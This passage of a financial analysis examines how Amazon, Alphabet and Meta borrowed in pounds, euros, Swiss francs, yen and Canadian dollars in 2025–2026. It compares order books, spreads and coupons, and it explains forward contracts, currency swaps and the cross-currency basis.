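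About half of the gap between Alphabet's ratio of orders to bonds sold (5.4) and Amazon's (2.5) comes from the bonds' maturities. Amazon sold nothing longer than 19 years, whereas Alphabet's most popular bonds matured in 32 and 100 years. Alphabet's other three tranches drew £12.8 billion of orders for £3.25 billion of bonds, a ratio of 3.9. Amazon's final order book was only 17% smaller than that £12.8 billion. The rest of the gap is split almost evenly between Amazon's fewer orders and the larger amount it sold.

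Alphabet's order book also seems to have overstated demand for its longest bonds. The spread on the 100-year bond widened from 120 basis points to 123 in the ten days after the sale, and the price rose only because gilt yields fell. If investors had wanted another £8.8 billion of the bond at 120, many would have bought it in the market and pushed the spread down. The spread on the 2058 bond, which had the second-highest cover ratio, also widened, while that on the three-year bond narrowed by five basis points. Greg Venizelos of St James's Place, a wealth manager, told City AM that demand for the 100-year bond looked "solid rather than exceptional". Bids for it were probably more inflated than usual, because the banks give most of such a bond to long-term holders.

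Spreads are better evidence. The next table compares bonds of similar maturity, using Bysouth for Alphabet and Credit Flow Research for Amazon.

| Approximate term | Alphabet, February | Amazon, September | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 45 | 53 | 8 |
| 6 to 7 years | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| 12 to 19 years | 55 (2041) | 90 (2038) and 93 (2045) | 35 to 38 |

Amazon paid more than Alphabet at every maturity, and the gap was wider on longer bonds. Credit ratings explain part of the gap, since Amazon is rated one step below Alphabet at S&P and two at Moody's. Investors had also become warier of the whole group by September, as the wider spread on Alphabet's 100-year bond in July suggests. Comparing Amazon's September bonds with Alphabet's February ones therefore mixes the difference between the companies with seven months of change in the market. The fairest test would compare Amazon's six-year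 bond with Alphabet's 2032 bond on the same September day, because they mature only two months apart.

The three-year gilt yield had also risen, from about 3.65% when Alphabet sold its bonds to about 4.67% when Amazon did. The effect on demand is unclear. A higher yield appeals to an insurer that wants to fix its income for 19 years, but investors who had lost money on earlier bonds may have been reluctant to buy more.

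Even so, Shannon was right that demand had weakened. Amazon offered wider spreads than Alphabet and still received fewer orders for comparable bonds, which inflated order books alone can hardly explain. He attributed the weaker demand to the hyperscalers' sustained borrowing, and this explanation has some support because fund managers limit how much they lend to any one industry. But Amazon was new to sterling, so funds that buy only sterling bonds owned none of its debt.

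Nuwan Goonetilleke, head of capital markets at the insurer Phoenix Group, predicted in February that other hyperscalers would follow Alphabet into sterling. Amazon did, but no other hyperscaler appears to have sold bonds in pounds between 9 September and early December. The large sales in November were in euros, and demand for them varied widely. Kitson (2026) reported in *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* that Alphabet received just over €17 billion of orders for €6 billion of bonds, a cover ratio of about 2.8. Less than two weeks later, Meta sold its first bonds in euros. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* that it received a record €53 billion of orders for €9 billion of bonds, which yielded as much as 6.4%. The cover ratio was 5.9, higher than for Alphabet's sterling bonds.

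## Amazon's and Alphabet's sales in euros

On 11 March 2026, six months before its sterling sale, Amazon raised €14.5 billion (about $16.8 billion) in its first sale of euro bonds. No company had sold more in euros at once, according to GlobalCapital's *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut*. Amazon had sold $37 billion of dollar bonds the day before. Together the two sales exceeded the $49 billion that the US telephone company Verizon raised in 2013, until then the largest corporate bond sale, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026).

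### Eight tranches in a volatile week

That Monday, the war in the Middle East drove oil prices up by 30%, and no company could sell new bonds in the US market. Prices steadied overnight, and Amazon announced its dollar and euro sales at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning in New York, too late to finish a sale in Europe that day. A banker told IFR that the lead managers put the dollar sale first because they expected it to influence the euro sale. Euro investors could therefore see what Amazon had paid in dollars before they bid.

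Amazon had aimed to raise at least €10 billion, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*, which means it sold up to 45% more than planned. The table uses the terms in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US regulator.

| Maturity | Amount sold | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | €1.75bn | Floating |
| 2028 | €1.25bn | 2.800% |
| 2030 | €2.00bn | 3.100% |
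| 2032 | €2.25bn | 3.350% |
| 2035 | €2.50bn | 3.700% |
| 2039 | €2.25bn | 4.050% |
| 2045 | €1.25bn | 4.450% |
| 2064 | €1.25bn | 4.850% |

The interest on the floating-rate bonds rises and falls with short-term euro interest rates. Amazon pays about €472 million a year in interest on the other seven tranches, or 3.7% of the €12.75 billion it borrowed through them. Investors paid €14.473 billion for all the bonds, slightly less than face value, and the banks kept about €26 million of that. IFR had expected the banks to earn more than €50 million.

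The two longest tranches raised only 17% of the money in the euro sale, compared with 41% from the 32-year and 100-year bonds in Alphabet's sterling sale. Demand for very long bonds is probably less concentrated in the euro market, where British final-salary pension schemes are not the main buyers.

Orders for the dollar and euro bonds together came to $158 billion. Transport Topics puts orders for the dollar bonds at about $126 billion, which leaves roughly $32 billion, or €28 billion, for the euro bonds. This estimate is rough because the two totals may come from different stages of the sale. It gives a cover ratio of 1.9, lower than the 2.5 that Gordon Shannon read as a warning in Amazon's sterling sale. The ratio is low partly because Amazon sold so much. With the same orders and only €10 billion of bonds, it would have been 2.8.

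### Why Amazon paid more than Alphabet

GlobalCapital reports that Amazon paid investors somewhat more than Alphabet did. One reason is that Amazon has lower credit ratings. Its spending plans also made it look riskier that month. According to IFR, Amazon intended to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026 and invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and these plans would make its free cash flow negative.

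The size of the sale also affected the spread. All buyers of a tranche get the same spread, so a company that wants to sell more has to offer one wide enough for the least eager buyer it needs. Advisor Perspectives' column *Amazon’s Mega Bond Sale Is Cheap — For a Reason* (2026), published during the sale, argues that Amazon priced its bonds cheaply because there were so many of them. Investors could also expect more bonds later. John Servidea of JP Morgan, the bank that coordinated both sales, told IFR that hyperscalers might sell as much as $400 billion of bonds in 2026.

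These causes are difficult to separate, and Alphabet's next euro sale, in May, is little help. Its coupons were 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points higher than Amazon's on the bonds due in 2030, 2032, 2039 and 2045, but by then the European Central Bank was signalling that it would raise interest rates, which makes borrowing in euros more expensive for everyone. The higher coupons therefore do not mean that investors had come to prefer Amazon.

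### Alphabet's four sales and Meta's first

Alphabet began borrowing in euros almost a year before Amazon. It sold bonds with five maturities in April 2025 and nearly as much again in November, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026). Both sales had low interest rates by later standards. The bonds listed in Alphabet's *Quarterly Report* (2026) include one due in 2028 with a 2.375% coupon and one due in 2054 with a 4% coupon.

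The next table lists the hyperscalers' euro sales since then. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Company | Amount sold | Maturities | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Alphabet | €6.75bn | 2029 to 2054 | €31.5bn at the peak |
| November 2025 | Alphabet | €6.5bn | from 2028 | – |
| March 2026 | Amazon | €14.5bn | 2028 to 2064 | about €28bn (estimate) |
| May 2026 | Alphabet | €9bn | 2030 to 2063 | – |
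| 2 November 2026 | Alphabet | €6bn | 2 to 19 years | €17.1bn |
| 4 November 2026 | Meta | €9bn | 2031 to 2065 | €53bn |

The 2026 sales add up to €38.5 billion, almost three times the total for 2025. Microsoft and Oracle appear to have sold no euro bonds in either year.

GlobalCapital's *Alphabet raises €6.75bn after searching euro market for first time* is the source for the peak orders in Alphabet's first sale. The peak is slightly higher than the €31 billion of orders that the brewer AB InBev received in 2016. Reports in November 2026 still described AB InBev's total as the European record for a company, probably because the record is based on final orders. Some of Alphabet's investors would have withdrawn as the spread narrowed.

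Alphabet's May sale had six tranches of €1.25 billion to €1.75 billion each, with coupons from 3.2% to 4.8%, according to *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) by its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb.

Conditions were much less favourable by November, as worries about the pace of AI spending had led investors to sell corporate bonds. Eastmoney's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026) reports that spreads on Alphabet's existing euro bonds had widened by as much as 0.6 percentage points since they began trading. Alphabet had to offer wider spreads than in May on all seven tranches. The longest bonds, due in 19 years, attracted the most demand.

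Two days later, Meta sold more bonds than Alphabet and received three times the orders. Its banks initially offered about 140 basis points over swaps on the shortest bonds and 370 on the longest, then cut both by 37, to 103 and 333. If they cut the other four tranches by similar amounts, the reductions save Meta about €33 million a year. Ehsan (2026) calculated in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* that Meta's spreads were still 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide as Alphabet's on bonds of similar maturity.

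The table below compares what the three companies paid on two groups of bonds. The March and May figures are coupons, which were close to the yields, and the November figures are yields.

| Maturity | Amazon, March | Alphabet, May | Alphabet, November | Meta, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2038 or 2039 | 4.05% | 4.10% | 4.89% | 5.43% |
| 2044 or 2045 | 4.45% | 4.50% | about 5.3% | 6.05% |

Alphabet's borrowing costs rose by about 0.8 percentage points in six months. The spreads on its older bonds had widened by up to 0.6 points, so investors' doubts about hyperscalers may explain more of the increase than the general level of interest rates. By Rijo's calculation, Meta pays €479 million a year on its €9 billion of bonds, slightly more than Amazon pays on its €12.75 billion of fixed-rate bonds.

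Meta's credit is weaker than Alphabet's. S&P rates Meta AA-, two steps lower, and on 30 October changed its outlook to negative, which means a downgrade has become more likely. Meta's free cash flow had turned negative, but so had Alphabet's, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026).

Meta seems to have received so many more orders mainly because it paid more. Even investors wary of AI spending found its yields hard to ignore, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026). Meta was also new to the market, whereas Alphabet had already sold €22.25 billion of euro bonds. Some investors limit how much they lend to any one company, as Randy Vogel of Wilmington Trust explained in Marketplace's *Why Alphabet and other big tech firms are raising money in euros* (2026). A fund that had reached its limit for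 Alphabet could still buy Meta's bonds.

### How the euro market became deep enough

The euro market was already deeper in 2016 than its reputation suggested, though US companies long regarded it as too shallow for their largest sales. A market is deep if a borrower can sell a large amount without offering a much wider spread than it would on a small one. AB InBev sold €13.25 billion of bonds in March 2016, only 9% less than Amazon sold ten years later. The bigger change since then is that the market can take several such sales in one year.

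AB InBev's sale came days after the European Central Bank announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Its holdings of these bonds grew to more than €300 billion over the next six years. The bank bought only bonds issued by companies based in the euro area, which excluded those that Amazon and Alphabet sell directly from the United States. But investors who sold bonds to the bank had cash to reinvest, and many bought similar bonds from other companies. This pushed yields down and gave American companies a reason to borrow in euros.

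These purchases cannot directly explain the demand in 2026, because the central bank stopped adding to its holdings in 2022 and no longer replaces bonds that mature. Private investors therefore had to absorb the hyperscalers' bonds while the largest buyer was withdrawing. Higher yields probably helped attract them. Amazon's 2045 bonds pay 4.45%, whereas around 2020 many highly rated companies' euro bonds yielded less than 1%, too little for an insurer that had promised its customers more.

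Carlo De Luca of Gamma Capital Markets told Morningstar that hyperscalers go to Europe for its long-term investors, such as insurers, pension funds and bond managers. Foreign borrowers more broadly have found more buyers there. International bond sales in euros grew by nearly 50% in 2025, and together with loans they exceeded $1.1 trillion, the most since the currency began. These figures measure supply, but spreads were unusually narrow at the time, so demand must have grown roughly as fast.

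The bonds also appealed to European investors because few of the bonds they owned were from technology companies. Banks and industrial companies had dominated the market, and most euro-area companies that sell bonds have lower ratings than Amazon or Alphabet. At the end of 2025, technology made up 3.97% of Morningstar's index of euro corporate bonds, so a fund manager who wanted to spread risk across industries had good reason to buy more technology bonds.

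The technology share had risen to 4.82% by the time Morningstar reported on the 2026 sales. If the €23.5 billion that Amazon and Alphabet sold in March and May accounts for the whole increase, the index covers about €2.6 trillion of bonds. On that estimate, Amazon's record sale added only about 0.6% to the index. The share of US companies rose from 19.58% to 20.12%, which was less than the rise in the technology share, so the share of other US borrowers must have fallen slightly.

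Shreena Dasani of the investment firm Neuberger Berman told Morningstar that "the European market is no longer purely European". She also said the five largest technology companies sold more investment-grade euro debt in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous years combined. That is probably an exaggeration, since Alphabet alone had sold €13.25 billion in 2025, and Apple and Microsoft each borrowed billions of euros in the 2010s.

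The week of Alphabet's May sale offers more direct evidence of the euro market's depth. The Dutch bank ING considered whether to sell bonds on the same day and went ahead. It received €8.7 billion of orders, according to GlobalCapital's *Fear not the hyperscalers*. Banks and other financial companies sold more than €21 billion of bonds that week at attractive spreads, even though Alphabet's sale was the fourth-largest corporate sale ever in euros.

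But that was a good week, and some investors who buy bank bonds would not have considered Alphabet's anyway. In a harder test in November, investors still bought €15 billion of bonds from Alphabet and Meta in three days, but they required much wider spreads. De Luca warns that further sales could crowd out European companies, a risk that European Central Bank staff have also examined.

### Why Amazon's yields were lower in euros than in pounds

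Amazon's euro bonds due in 2045 have a coupon of 4.45%, while its sterling bonds due in the same year yielded about 6.7% in September, as Bahceli reported. That gap of about 2.25 percentage points is about the same for three-year loans. Amazon paid about 5.2% to borrow pounds for three years, while its euro bonds due in 2028 and 2030 suggest a rate of roughly 2.95% in euros.

Most of this gap reflects higher general interest rates in pounds than in euros. The British government had to pay about 5.77% on its 2045 gilt in September. If Amazon had borrowed pounds at that rate, with no spread, it would still have paid 1.3 percentage points more than in euros. General interest rates therefore account for more than three-fifths of the gap on the 2045 bonds, since Amazon also paid a spread in euros. If that spread was half as wide as the sterling one, they account for about four-fifths.

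Meta's sale provides a second check. Its 2044 bonds yielded 6.05%, 2.63 points above the swap rate, so the euro swap rate for that maturity was about 3.4%. The 2045 gilt yielded about 2.35 points more than that in September, a slightly larger gap than the one between Amazon's two bonds. The comparison is approximate because it is between a swap rate and a government bond yield, and the dates are two months apart.

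The difference at short maturities comes largely from the rates investors expected the two central banks to set. Amazon's two-year euro bonds paid 2.8% in March, which means investors expected the European Central Bank's rate to average less than that. Three-year gilts yielded about 4.67% in September because investors expected a much higher rate from the Bank of England.

Some of the gap reflects the six months between the sales. Alphabet's euro borrowing costs rose considerably between May and November, and Amazon would probably have paid more than 4.45% if it had sold its 2045 euro bonds in September. A company that needs dollars also wouldn't save the whole gap, because the cost of exchanging euro payments for dollar ones offsets much of the benefit of a low euro rate.

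## Swiss franc and yen sales, and what a low interest rate really costs

Alphabet and Amazon paid even lower coupons in Swiss francs than in euros. On 10 February 2026, the day of its sterling sale, Alphabet sold 3.055 billion francs (about $3.95 billion) of bonds, according to Homburger (2026), a Swiss law firm that advised it. GlobalCapital's *Switzerland could be the next feeding ground for hungry hypers* (2026) reports that this was the largest sale in the currency by a foreign company at the time. Amazon followed in the week of 11 May with 2.82 billion francs ($3.6 billion). Its sale had six tranches, a record for the market, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026).

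The table combines Homburger's figures for Alphabet with figures for Amazon from AWP (2026), a Swiss news agency. The last two columns give Amazon's spreads in basis points.

| Maturity | Alphabet: amount | Alphabet: coupon | Amazon: amount | Amazon: coupon | Over swaps | Over Swiss government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 905m | 0.427% | 900m | 0.835% | 55 | 69 |
| 2032 | 700m | 0.890% | 585m | 1.200% | 75 | 95 |
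| 2035 | – | – | 475m | 1.448% | 85 | 109 |
| 2036 | 575m | 1.253% | – | – | – | – |
| 2038 | – | – | 390m | 1.675% | 95 | 124 |
| 2041 | 455m | 1.582% | – | – | – | – |
| 2044 | – | – | 245m | 1.939% | 108 | 138 |
| 2051 | 420m | 1.868% | 225m | 2.083% | 118 | 153 |

Alphabet pays about 32 million francs a year in interest, or 1.06% of what it borrowed. Amazon borrowed less but pays about 37 million, or 1.33%. As with the sterling bonds, the rates differ both because Amazon has lower credit ratings and because the companies sold their bonds months apart.

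In the Swiss franc sale, Amazon's banks offered investors a range of spreads for each tranche and settled near the middle of each range, while Amazon raised the size of the sale several times. In the sterling sale, the banks cut every spread well below the initial guidance. Amazon seems to have used the Swiss demand mainly to borrow more rather than to lower its spreads.

### Who lent the francs

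Amazon sold all six tranches at face value, so each coupon is also the bond's yield. Subtracting the spread gives the yield on Swiss government bonds, which was only about 0.15% for three years and 0.55% for 25. The spread made up more than four-fifths of Amazon's yield on the shortest bond and almost three-quarters on the longest, compared with about a tenth when it borrowed in pounds.

Amazon's spreads over government bonds were wider in francs than in pounds. On three-year bonds the spread was 69 basis points in francs and 53 in pounds, and on 12-year bonds it was 124 in francs and 90 in pounds. Its franc coupons were low because Swiss interest rates were low, with the central bank's rate at zero.

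Low rates also help to explain who bought the bonds. Investors paid for a significant part of Alphabet's sale by selling Swiss government bonds, according to the asset manager Vontobel's *The AI impact on investment grade, high yield, and Swiss bond markets* (2026). In May, switching from a nine-year government bond to Amazon's 2035 bond quadrupled an investor's income, from about 0.36% to 1.45% a year. The selling in February raised the yield on ten-year government bonds by about 15 basis points relative to swaps. Spreads on A-rated companies' bonds also widened temporarily, by five to ten basis points.

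These are large movements for a sale of about $4 billion, and they reflect how small the corporate market is. Companies had sold 5.5 billion francs of bonds in 2026 by the second half of February, and Alphabet accounted for more than half of that. Christian Spahn of Deutsche Bank said the year's total could exceed 25 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Bond Market Eyes Blowout Sales Boosted by Alphabet’s Debut* (2026). If he was right, Alphabet and Amazon supplied up to 23% of it in two sales. The whole market, which includes governments, banks and other borrowers, is much larger, with almost 100 billion francs of bonds sold in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Touts Record Number of New Bonds and Issuers on Swiss Market* (2026).

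Sven Wagner of the fund manager Swisscanto told Morningstar that the two companies made up about 3.5% of the Swiss corporate bond index after the May sale. That is consistent with the 5.875 billion francs of bonds they had sold, since the index covers more than 160 billion. Wagner expects hyperscalers to keep selling bonds in francs. In October, *Franken-Anleihenmarkt boomt dank US-Techkonzernen* (Rychlewska, 2026) still attributed a boom in the Swiss market to US technology companies.

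### Alphabet's week in Tokyo

Alphabet began its first yen sale on Monday 11 May, days after borrowing in euros and Canadian dollars. Its executives stayed up all night to speak to investors in Tokyo, according to Bloomberg's *AI Bond Binge Overwhelms Wall Street, Pushes Alphabet Abroad*. Over the following days, the banks passed the order book from Tokyo to London to New York and back.

Alphabet's yen bond sale ended on Friday 15 May and raised ¥576.5 billion ($3.6 billion). The previous record for a foreign company was about a quarter smaller, at ¥430 billion, set by Berkshire Hathaway in 2019, according to Reuters' *Alphabet sells yen bonds worth $3.6 billion* (2026). Alphabet had planned eight tranches but sold seven. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural ¥576.5 Billion Offering* (2026) gives their terms.

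| Maturity | Amount sold | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | ¥135.5bn | 1.965% |
| 2031 | ¥200.5bn | 2.412% |
| 2033 | ¥123.2bn | 2.822% |
| 2036 | ¥64.9bn | 3.189% |
| 2041 | ¥19.1bn | 3.713% |
| 2056 | ¥9.3bn | 4.395% |
| 2066 | ¥24.0bn | 4.599% |

Alphabet pays about ¥15.3 billion a year in interest on its yen bonds, or 2.6% of the amount borrowed. It must repay 80% of the money within seven years. The 30-year and 40-year bonds raised less than 6% of the total, a far smaller share than its longest bonds raised when it borrowed in pounds.

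Yen borrowing was cheap only at shorter maturities, so a borrower attracted by low rates had little reason to sell long yen bonds. At a maturity of around five years, the yen coupon was about 0.8 percentage points lower than on the euro bonds Alphabet sold the same month. At around 40 years, it was only 0.2 points lower.

Mizuho Securities, one of the banks that ran the sale, told Reuters that demand was strong among both Japanese and foreign investors, but it did not say how much each group bought. The five-year notes, the largest tranche, paid 50 basis points over swaps, according to Fukase's *Alphabet sells biggest yen bond on record by foreign issuer*. The ten-year bonds paid 3.189%, compared with 2.67% on a Japanese government bond. The Financial Times' *It's not just SpaceX* calls the five-year coupon "measly" but explains why it would appeal to a fund that invests mainly in Japan.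 Such a fund earns half a percentage point more than the local benchmark rate for very little risk.

Taketoshi Tsuchiya of Fujiwara Capital told Fukase that Japanese investors were eager for yield and willing to buy bonds from famous companies, while American investors seemed to be tiring. The prices support part of this. According to Bloomberg's *Aflac Follows Alphabet Into Japan’s Booming Yen Bond Market* (2026), the US insurer Aflac paid 3.482% to borrow yen for ten years, almost 0.3 percentage points more than Alphabet had paid days earlier. Investors therefore charged Alphabet, a newcomer with better credit ratings, less than Aflac, which regularly sells bonds in yen.

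Foreign companies' yen bond sales had reached ¥1.6 trillion for the year, nearly four times the earlier total. Alphabet's sale made up over a third of the ¥1.6 trillion, but the rest was still more than double the earlier total.

### Why a 2.4% yen loan is not simply cheaper

In November 2026, Alphabet sold bonds in Hong Kong dollars and Singapore dollars at the same time. It paid 4.35% for two years and 4.70% for five in Hong Kong dollars, while its yields in Singapore dollars started at 2.5%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). The risk of Alphabet defaulting was the same in both currencies. Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, which keeps its interest rates close to American ones. The Singapore dollar can rise, and lenders accept less interest in a currency they expect to gain value.

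Anyone who borrows yen and spends dollars has to buy yen back later, at a price nobody knows yet. A company can remove this risk with a forward contract, in which a bank agrees today to exchange the two currencies on a future date at a fixed rate, called the forward exchange rate. The rate for exchanging them immediately is the spot rate. With both rates expressed in yen per dollar, the rule is

forward = spot × (1 + yen rate) ÷ (1 + dollar rate).

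(For rates expressed in dollars per yen, the two interest rates change places.)

Suppose the spot rate is 160 yen per dollar, banks lend to each other for a year at 1.9% in yen and 4% in dollars, and a company can borrow yen at 2.4%. The yen figures are close to those for Alphabet's five-year notes. The one-year forward rate is then about 156.8 yen per dollar (160 × 1.019 ÷ 1.04).

The company needs $100 million, so it borrows ¥16 billion and converts it at the spot rate. A year later it owes ¥16.384 billion. It buys these yen for $104.5 million, at the forward rate it agreed at the start. The loan has cost about 4.5% in dollars, although the lenders received only 2.4% in yen.

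The 4.5% is the dollar rate of 4% plus the spread of roughly half a point that the company paid in yen. The low Japanese interest rate is no longer part of the calculation. Borrowing in yen saves money only if the company would have paid a spread wider than half a point in dollars.

Banks would profit from a breach of this rule, and their trades would correct it. If the forward rate were also 160, a bank could borrow ¥16 billion at 1.9%, convert it into $100 million and lend that at 4%. After a year it would have $104 million, which it would exchange for ¥16.64 billion under the forward contract. It would repay ¥16.304 billion and keep ¥336 million, about $2.1 million, without taking any exchange-rate risk. Other banks would do the same, and their forward sales of dollars would push the forward rate down to about 156.8, where the profit would disappear. Economists call this rule covered interest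 parity, "covered" because the forward contract removes the exchange-rate risk.

### Leaving the loan unhedged

The company could also leave out the forward contract and buy yen at whatever the spot rate turns out to be. The cost then depends mostly on the exchange rate.

| Yen per dollar after a year | Dollars needed to repay | Cost of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 176 | $93.1m | −6.9% |
| 160 | $102.4m | 2.4% |
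| 156.8 | $104.5m | 4.5% |
| 144 | $113.8m | 13.8% |

The company pays 2.4% only if the exchange rate does not move. A 2% rise in the yen is enough to erase the advantage over the hedged loan, and a rise to 144 per dollar costs more than three times as much as hedging would have. If the yen falls to 176 per dollar, the company pays back fewer dollars than it borrowed.

The dollar lost 13% against the Swiss franc in 2025, Bloomberg reports. A company that borrowed francs at 1% at the start of that year, converted them to dollars to spend and repaid the loan at the end would have paid about 16% in dollar terms. Kamal Sharma of Bank of America described borrowing in francs or yen as "another form of carry". A carry trade is a bet that a currency with low interest rates will not rise enough to cancel the saving, and a company building a data centre has no particular reason to make that bet. Research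 since the 1980s has found that such currencies have often risen by less than forward rates implied, so carry trades have made money on average, with occasional heavy losses.

A borrower that already earns yen, however, can pay its yen interest from that income, as Aflac can with premiums from its large insurance business in Japan. If the yen rises, Aflac's debt costs more in dollars, but its Japanese earnings are worth more too. Alphabet and Amazon also have customers in Japan and Switzerland. Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas, which led sales for both companies, told Bahceli that they were mainly keeping the money in the currency they raised it in.

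### How a currency swap works

A forward contract suits a one-year loan with a single repayment. For a bond that pays interest for years, companies use a currency swap, which covers all the payments in one contract.

If the same company sells a five-year bond of ¥16 billion, it gives the ¥16 billion to a bank on the first day and receives $100 million. Each year the bank pays the company ¥384 million, which covers the interest on the bonds, and the company pays the bank about $4.5 million. After five years the company returns the $100 million and gets back ¥16 billion, which it uses to repay the bonds. This final exchange uses the original rate of 160, however the yen has moved. If the spot rate is 144 by then, the company receives yen worth $111 million for its $100 million.

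For the company, the bond has become a dollar loan at about 4.5%. The company still faces the risk that the bank fails while the swap is worth a lot to the company. The two sides usually limit this risk by handing over cash or securities as the swap's value changes.

### The cross-currency basis

If covered interest parity held exactly, a company could compare spreads in different currencies and ignore the interest rates. Until the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, it nearly did. Since then, market forward rates and swap prices have often departed from the rule, and the size of the departure is the cross-currency basis. It is normally expressed as an addition to the foreign interest rate, so that

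forward = spot × (1 + yen rate + basis) ÷ (1 + dollar rate).

A basis of −30 basis points lowers the forward rate in the example from 156.8 to 156.3, and the hedged loan then costs 4.8% instead of 4.5%. With a basis of +30, it costs 4.2%. A negative basis therefore makes foreign borrowing more expensive for a company that wants dollars and reduces the cost for one that raises dollars and wants yen.

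As a rule of thumb, borrowing in yen and swapping into dollars is cheaper if

dollar spread > yen spread − basis,

with all spreads measured over swap rates. Suppose the company would pay a spread of 70 basis points on a dollar bond. With no basis, the yen bond at 50 saves it 0.2 percentage points a year. With a basis of −30, the yen bond in effect costs 80 and is the worse choice by 0.1 points. On $3.6 billion, the amount Alphabet raised in yen, that is the difference between saving about $7 million a year and losing about $4 million.

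A negative basis means somebody is paying extra to obtain dollars through swaps. In Japan this demand comes largely from insurers, pension funds and banks, which hold savers' money in yen and so have to borrow dollars or exchange yen for them to buy American bonds. *Covered interest parity lost* (2016), by Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, attributes the basis to such hedging demand combined with tighter limits on the banks that could meet it. The paper also counts US companies that sell euro bonds and swap the money into dollars as a source of demand.

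Before the crisis, banks would have competed for the profit from the basis until it disappeared, but regulators now limit the total size of a bank's assets in relation to its capital, even when the assets carry almost no risk. At a basis of −30, a bank can borrow $100 million at 4%, convert it into yen, lend the yen at 1.9% and sell them forward for dollars, making a profit of about $307,000. If the bank must hold $4 million of its shareholders' money against this trade, the profit is a return of 7.7% before costs and tax. Many banks can earn more elsewhere, so the basis persists.

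Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan tested this explanation in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (2018). They found that the basis between the dollar and other major currencies averaged about a quarter of a percentage point in size from 2010 to 2016, more than trading costs or the risk of a bank failing could explain. The basis widened at the ends of quarters, when many banks report the size of their balance sheets to regulators. A one-week contract became more expensive in the last week of the quarter, when it would still be on the books on the reporting date. This is strong evidence that regulation plays a role, because the risk of a bank failing does not rise briefly at the end of each quarter.

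Du and colleagues also found that the basis tends to be most negative in currencies with low interest rates, such as the yen and the franc, and positive in some with higher rates, such as the Australian dollar. For a company that needs dollars, the lowest coupons have therefore tended to come with the most expensive swaps. In 2016 the yen basis exceeded half a percentage point at some maturities, enough to double the spread Alphabet paid on its five-year notes. Swaps had apparently become cheaper by February 2026, when Bloomberg listed low swap costs among the attractions of the franc market.

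Companies can benefit when the basis doesn't fully offset the difference in bond spreads between currencies. Gordon Liao, in *Credit Migration and Covered Interest Rate Parity* (2020), compared the spreads that investors required in different currencies for the same credit risk. The differences were large and long-lasting, but they moved closely with the basis, so swap costs offset much of the apparent saving. Companies' own borrowing contributes to this link. When many companies sell bonds in a currency with narrow spreads and swap the money into dollars, the new bonds widen the spreads and the swaps make the basis more negative, so the first few borrowers gain the most.

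This research casts doubt on a common explanation for the hyperscalers' sales, reported by Morningstar, that US companies can borrow more cheaply by selling euro bonds and swapping the money into dollars "due to the difference in interest rates". The forward rate cancels that difference, so any saving must come from a narrower spread or a favourable basis. Wagner says in the same article that Amazon's spreads in francs were similar to those in euros and clearly above those in dollars. Unless a positive basis exceeded the gap in spreads, Amazon would have paid more to raise dollars in Zurich than in New York, even though the coupon on its three-year franc bond was only 0.835%.

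## Sales in Canadian and Australian dollars

Amazon sold C$14 billion ($10.0 billion) of bonds in Canada on Monday 8 June 2026 and received the money that Friday. This was its second-largest sale in a foreign currency, after the euro sale in March, and the largest corporate bond offering in Canadian history, according to Osler's *Amazon in its $14-billion inaugural maple bond offering* (2026), a note by the law firm that advised Amazon. Alphabet held the previous Canadian record. It had raised C$8.5 billion in a sale that closed on 11 May, according to Osler's *Alphabet in its $8.5-billion inaugural maple bond offering* (2026).

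Amazon's terms in the table come from its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and Alphabet's come from the copy of its filing on Boardroom Alpha, a company-data service.

| Due | Amazon, June: amount | Amazon: coupon | Alphabet, May: amount | Alphabet: coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | C$1.25bn | 3.400% | – | – |
| 2031 | C$2.5bn | 3.700% | C$1.5bn | 3.650% |
| 2033 | C$2bn | 4.000% | C$2bn | 4.000% |
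| 2036 | C$3.5bn | 4.350% | C$2.25bn | 4.350% |
| 2056 | C$4.75bn | 5.000% | C$2.75bn | 5.000% |

Amazon pays about C$605 million a year in interest on these bonds, an average rate of 4.3%. Their average maturity is 14.8 years, compared with 9.6 for the sterling bonds Amazon sold in September, because a third of the money is due in 30 years. Investors paid C$13.967 billion for the bonds, slightly less than face value, and the banks kept about C$33 million of that.

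The two companies' coupons are identical on three of the four maturities they both sold, which is unexpected because Amazon has lower credit ratings and paid more than Alphabet in pounds and francs. Alphabet's banks first suggested 115 basis points for the 30-year bonds, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), and Amazon's banks first suggested about the same. Canadian investors seem to have treated the two as nearly equal risks, although the coupons are rounded to the nearest 0.05 points and government yields may have moved between the sales.

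Investors placed more than C$28 billion of orders for Amazon's Canadian-dollar bonds, according to *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics. Orders were therefore about twice the amount sold, a lower cover ratio than the 2.5 for Amazon's sterling bonds. The Canadian orders were worth more in US dollars, at about $20 billion compared with about $14.5 billion for the sterling orders, but the ratio was lower because Amazon sold so much more in Canada.

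### What Canadian investors charged

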